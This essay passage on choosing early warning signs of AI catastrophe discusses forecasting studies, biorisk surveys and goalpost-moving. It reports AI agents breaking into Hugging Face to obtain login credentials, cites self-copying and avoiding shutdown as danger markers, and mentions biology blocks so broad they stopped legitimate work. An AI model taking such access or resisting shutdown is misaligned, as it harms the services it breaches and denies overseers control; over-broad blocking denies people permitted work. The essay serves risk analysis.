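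The argument is stronger if AI can improve suddenly and unpredictably. Test scores can, as OpenAI's eight-week leap on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Some jumps in scores hide steady improvement in the underlying skill, as with the 32-step cyberattack, and testers can then get a warning by measuring partial progress. But they have to be running the tests already, so the possibility of sudden jumps is a good reason to prepare early, whether ability itself jumps or improves steadily.

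Precautions have downsides, and restrictions have the largest. Anthropic's biology blocks, for example, stopped so much legitimate work that the company loosened them. A broad limit on AI could delay medical research on a much larger scale, and some people would die waiting for treatments. The precautionary principle is not enough to decide between acting and waiting when both could lead to deaths.

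False alarms also make later warnings less credible. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Skeptics still use the episode to mock later warnings. Yet even an accurate warning of a 10% chance of disaster will look like a false alarm nine times out of ten. People who issue warnings can limit the damage to their credibility by giving a probability and saying what would lower it.

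A harder objection is that some warnings seem impossible to disprove. If no milestone can prove that AGI is near, and the absence of milestones can't prove that it is far away, it's hard to see what could count against the fear. Yudkowsky could answer that his claim is about timing, and that uncertainty about timing is a reason to start early. That is enough to justify research and planning, but not an expensive restriction, because the same reasoning could justify restricting almost any technology. People who want such restrictions should have to say what they expect to see if they are right, and what would change their minds.

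### Which events would change people's minds?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried, and put this question to them (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The less worried group consisted of two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

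Over eight weeks, participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median member of the less worried group spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 hours in the worried group. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the less worried group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

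Participants and organizers then proposed about 250 events that might change people's estimates by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. Both estimates matter because checking for an event that would greatly raise your estimate of the risk will, on average, change it little if you are almost certain the event won't happen.

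The table gives each group's median answers. The last column compares the events with what was known in December 2026.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of event, then risk if it happens | Less worried group: chance of event, then risk if it happens | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25%, 25% | 1%, 1% | No known finding of all three |
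| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 6% | 3%, 0.1% | Open until 2030 |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 28% | 5%, 1% | Open until 2030 |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 40% | 2%, 0.2% | No |
| A developer disables an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 30% | 5%, 0.2% | Arguably, in July 2026 |
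| AI solves novel math problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | Almost certainly |

Both groups thought the math result unlikely by 2030, but in November 2026 Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Both had also said that such a result would barely change their estimates. A famous proof doesn't bear on most of what the two groups disagree about, even though many people treat one as a turning point.

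People can disagree about whether a sign has appeared, as with the power-seeking question. OpenAI locked away its main model after its agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained login credentials. You could say that OpenAI disabled a system that had sought power, or that the agents were only trying to pass a test and that locking a model away doesn't destroy it.

The question closest to LeCun's complaint about household robots concerned a robotics milestone. Reaching that milestone would have raised the less worried group's median risk estimate only from 0.12% to 0.2%.

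### How little the best question explained

The evaluators' finding in the first row did the most to bring the two sides together. The institute illustrates this with one typical pair, whose estimates of the risk were 22.9% and 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because the worried person would become much more worried. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19.2. The pair's combined estimate gave a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, so:

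expected gap = 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best question would therefore narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, or 5% of the gap. Most of that would come from the worried person becoming less worried if nothing happened by 2030. The worried group also named observations that would reassure them, which partly answers the objection that the fear can't be disproved. For example, a widely accepted solution for keeping AI's goals in line with people's would have cut their median estimate to 2%.

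The less worried group couldn't have expected to move much, as a matter of arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't also expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that possibility alone would make the estimate higher than 0.1%:

0.10 × 1% = 0.1%

For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people they trusted had changed their minds. This fits Grace's remark that an announcement by Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than any technical result was. Following people who know more than you do can be sensible, but it means the two groups are waiting for different people to change their minds.

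Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the other group by 2450. They also disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Testing whether AI can learn like a cat wouldn't settle any of these disagreements.

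The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how the public or most AI researchers would react. A commenter on it argues that the worried side should learn more from its failure to persuade forecasters with good records. That is a serious point, but the forecasters earned those records mostly on questions settled within two years. In an earlier tournament in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025.

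Even the lower estimate doesn't justify ignoring the danger. A 0.12% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths. Several members of the less worried group called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk and a 25% risk of most people dying should lead to the same policies. Though skeptical about the probability, they weren't waiting for a marker before thinking about the risk.

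### A test that moved the experts

People change their risk estimates more when a test measures one step toward a particular harm. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That would be a disaster, but far from an existential one.

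The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If each rate lasted for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be:

- at 0.3% a year: 1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%
- at 1.5% a year: 1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%

Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone waiting for this result before preparing would have expected to have at least five years, and would have had almost none. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. So the survey identified both a marker and a response to it, which a general measure of ability rarely does.

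Later evidence had the opposite effect. The Active Site trial found that AI hadn't clearly helped novices complete a sequence of laboratory tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak after seeing the results. Their estimates also became much closer after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They said the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

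This is a better model for a marker than a famous proof or cat-level learning, because the result could reassure people as well as alarm them. But the same approach may not work as well for existential risk, because people agree more easily about laboratory skills than about whether AI will take over.

### Choosing signs that come early

One way to find markers that appear before the danger is obvious is to graph which advances depend on which, as Cremer and Whittlestone do. They call these markers canaries, after the birds that warned miners of poisonous gas. The best canaries are advances that many others depend on.

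Suppose the feared outcome is an AI that can run a hacking campaign for months without human help. Experts might draw arrows from lasting memory to long-term planning, learning from failed attacks, and coordinating many copies. They might draw only one arrow from writing convincing emails, straight to the final outcome. Lasting memory would then be the better canary, since progress on it would unlock several other abilities.

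The main danger of waiting for a marker is that AI may gain a worrying capability by a route the marker doesn't track. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested flexible memory as one of the canaries, or early warning signs, for human-level AI. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through shared notes, without any lasting memory inside the model, so someone watching only for better memory would have missed this route.

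If LeCun and Sutton are right about how much depends on animal-level learning, it is an important warning sign and people should watch for it closely. But the more routes to catastrophe there are that don't require it, the less reassuring its absence is. A group choosing warning signs should therefore include people who disagree about the danger, and ask them to look for ways that catastrophe could happen without each proposed sign appearing first.

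### Moving a goalpost or discarding a bad test

Skeptics should sometimes set a harder test after AI passes one, though worried people often accuse them of doing so every time. The way AI passes a test can show that the test was poor. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. By 1996, with computers close to the world champion's level, he said he had realized that chess didn't require thought. Yudkowsky similarly thinks the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997 mostly showed that a computer can play superb chess with techniques that don't generalize. He thought AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go in 2016, meant more, because it relied on fairly general methods.

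In 2023, Hofstadter said that advances in language models frightened him and had overturned some of his most basic beliefs. He changed his conclusion rather than changing the test to preserve it.

Researchers can also check whether a test was poor. Before publishing his essay, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. One named high scores on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Language models scored about 90% in 2019. Other researchers suspected that the models were exploiting accidental clues in the wording, so they wrote a larger set of questions and filtered out many of those clues. The models did noticeably worse on the new set. That drop is a good reason to distrust the first test, and the new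 set gave skeptics another test that AI could also pass.

LeCun's record is mixed. In January 2022, he said on a podcast that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. He asked for something smarter than a house cat in May 2024 and was still making the comparison in July 2026, so he hasn't changed that standard. By October 2026, he had conceded that AI does more than replay existing knowledge in mathematics and software. He is still confident that AI won't wipe out humanity, but that confidence never depended much on whether AI could match a cat.

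Sutton has moved a little toward the evidence. In 2025 he called language a small veneer on intelligence, and a year later he said its skilled use was about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. Etzioni's 2020 list of canaries, or warning signs, is a clearer test because he said in advance what should follow when one appeared. AI can now hold a substantive conversation, which was one of his canaries, so anyone who accepted his list should either start designing off-switches or explain what was wrong with that canary.

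The same standard applies to people who are worried. If they named a sign of danger and it appeared without any harm, they should say whether they now think the danger is smaller or the sign was a bad one. Anyone who proposes to wait for cat-level learning can make the standard easier to apply by writing down now which tasks would count, what they will do when AI can perform them, and which other evidence would make them act sooner.
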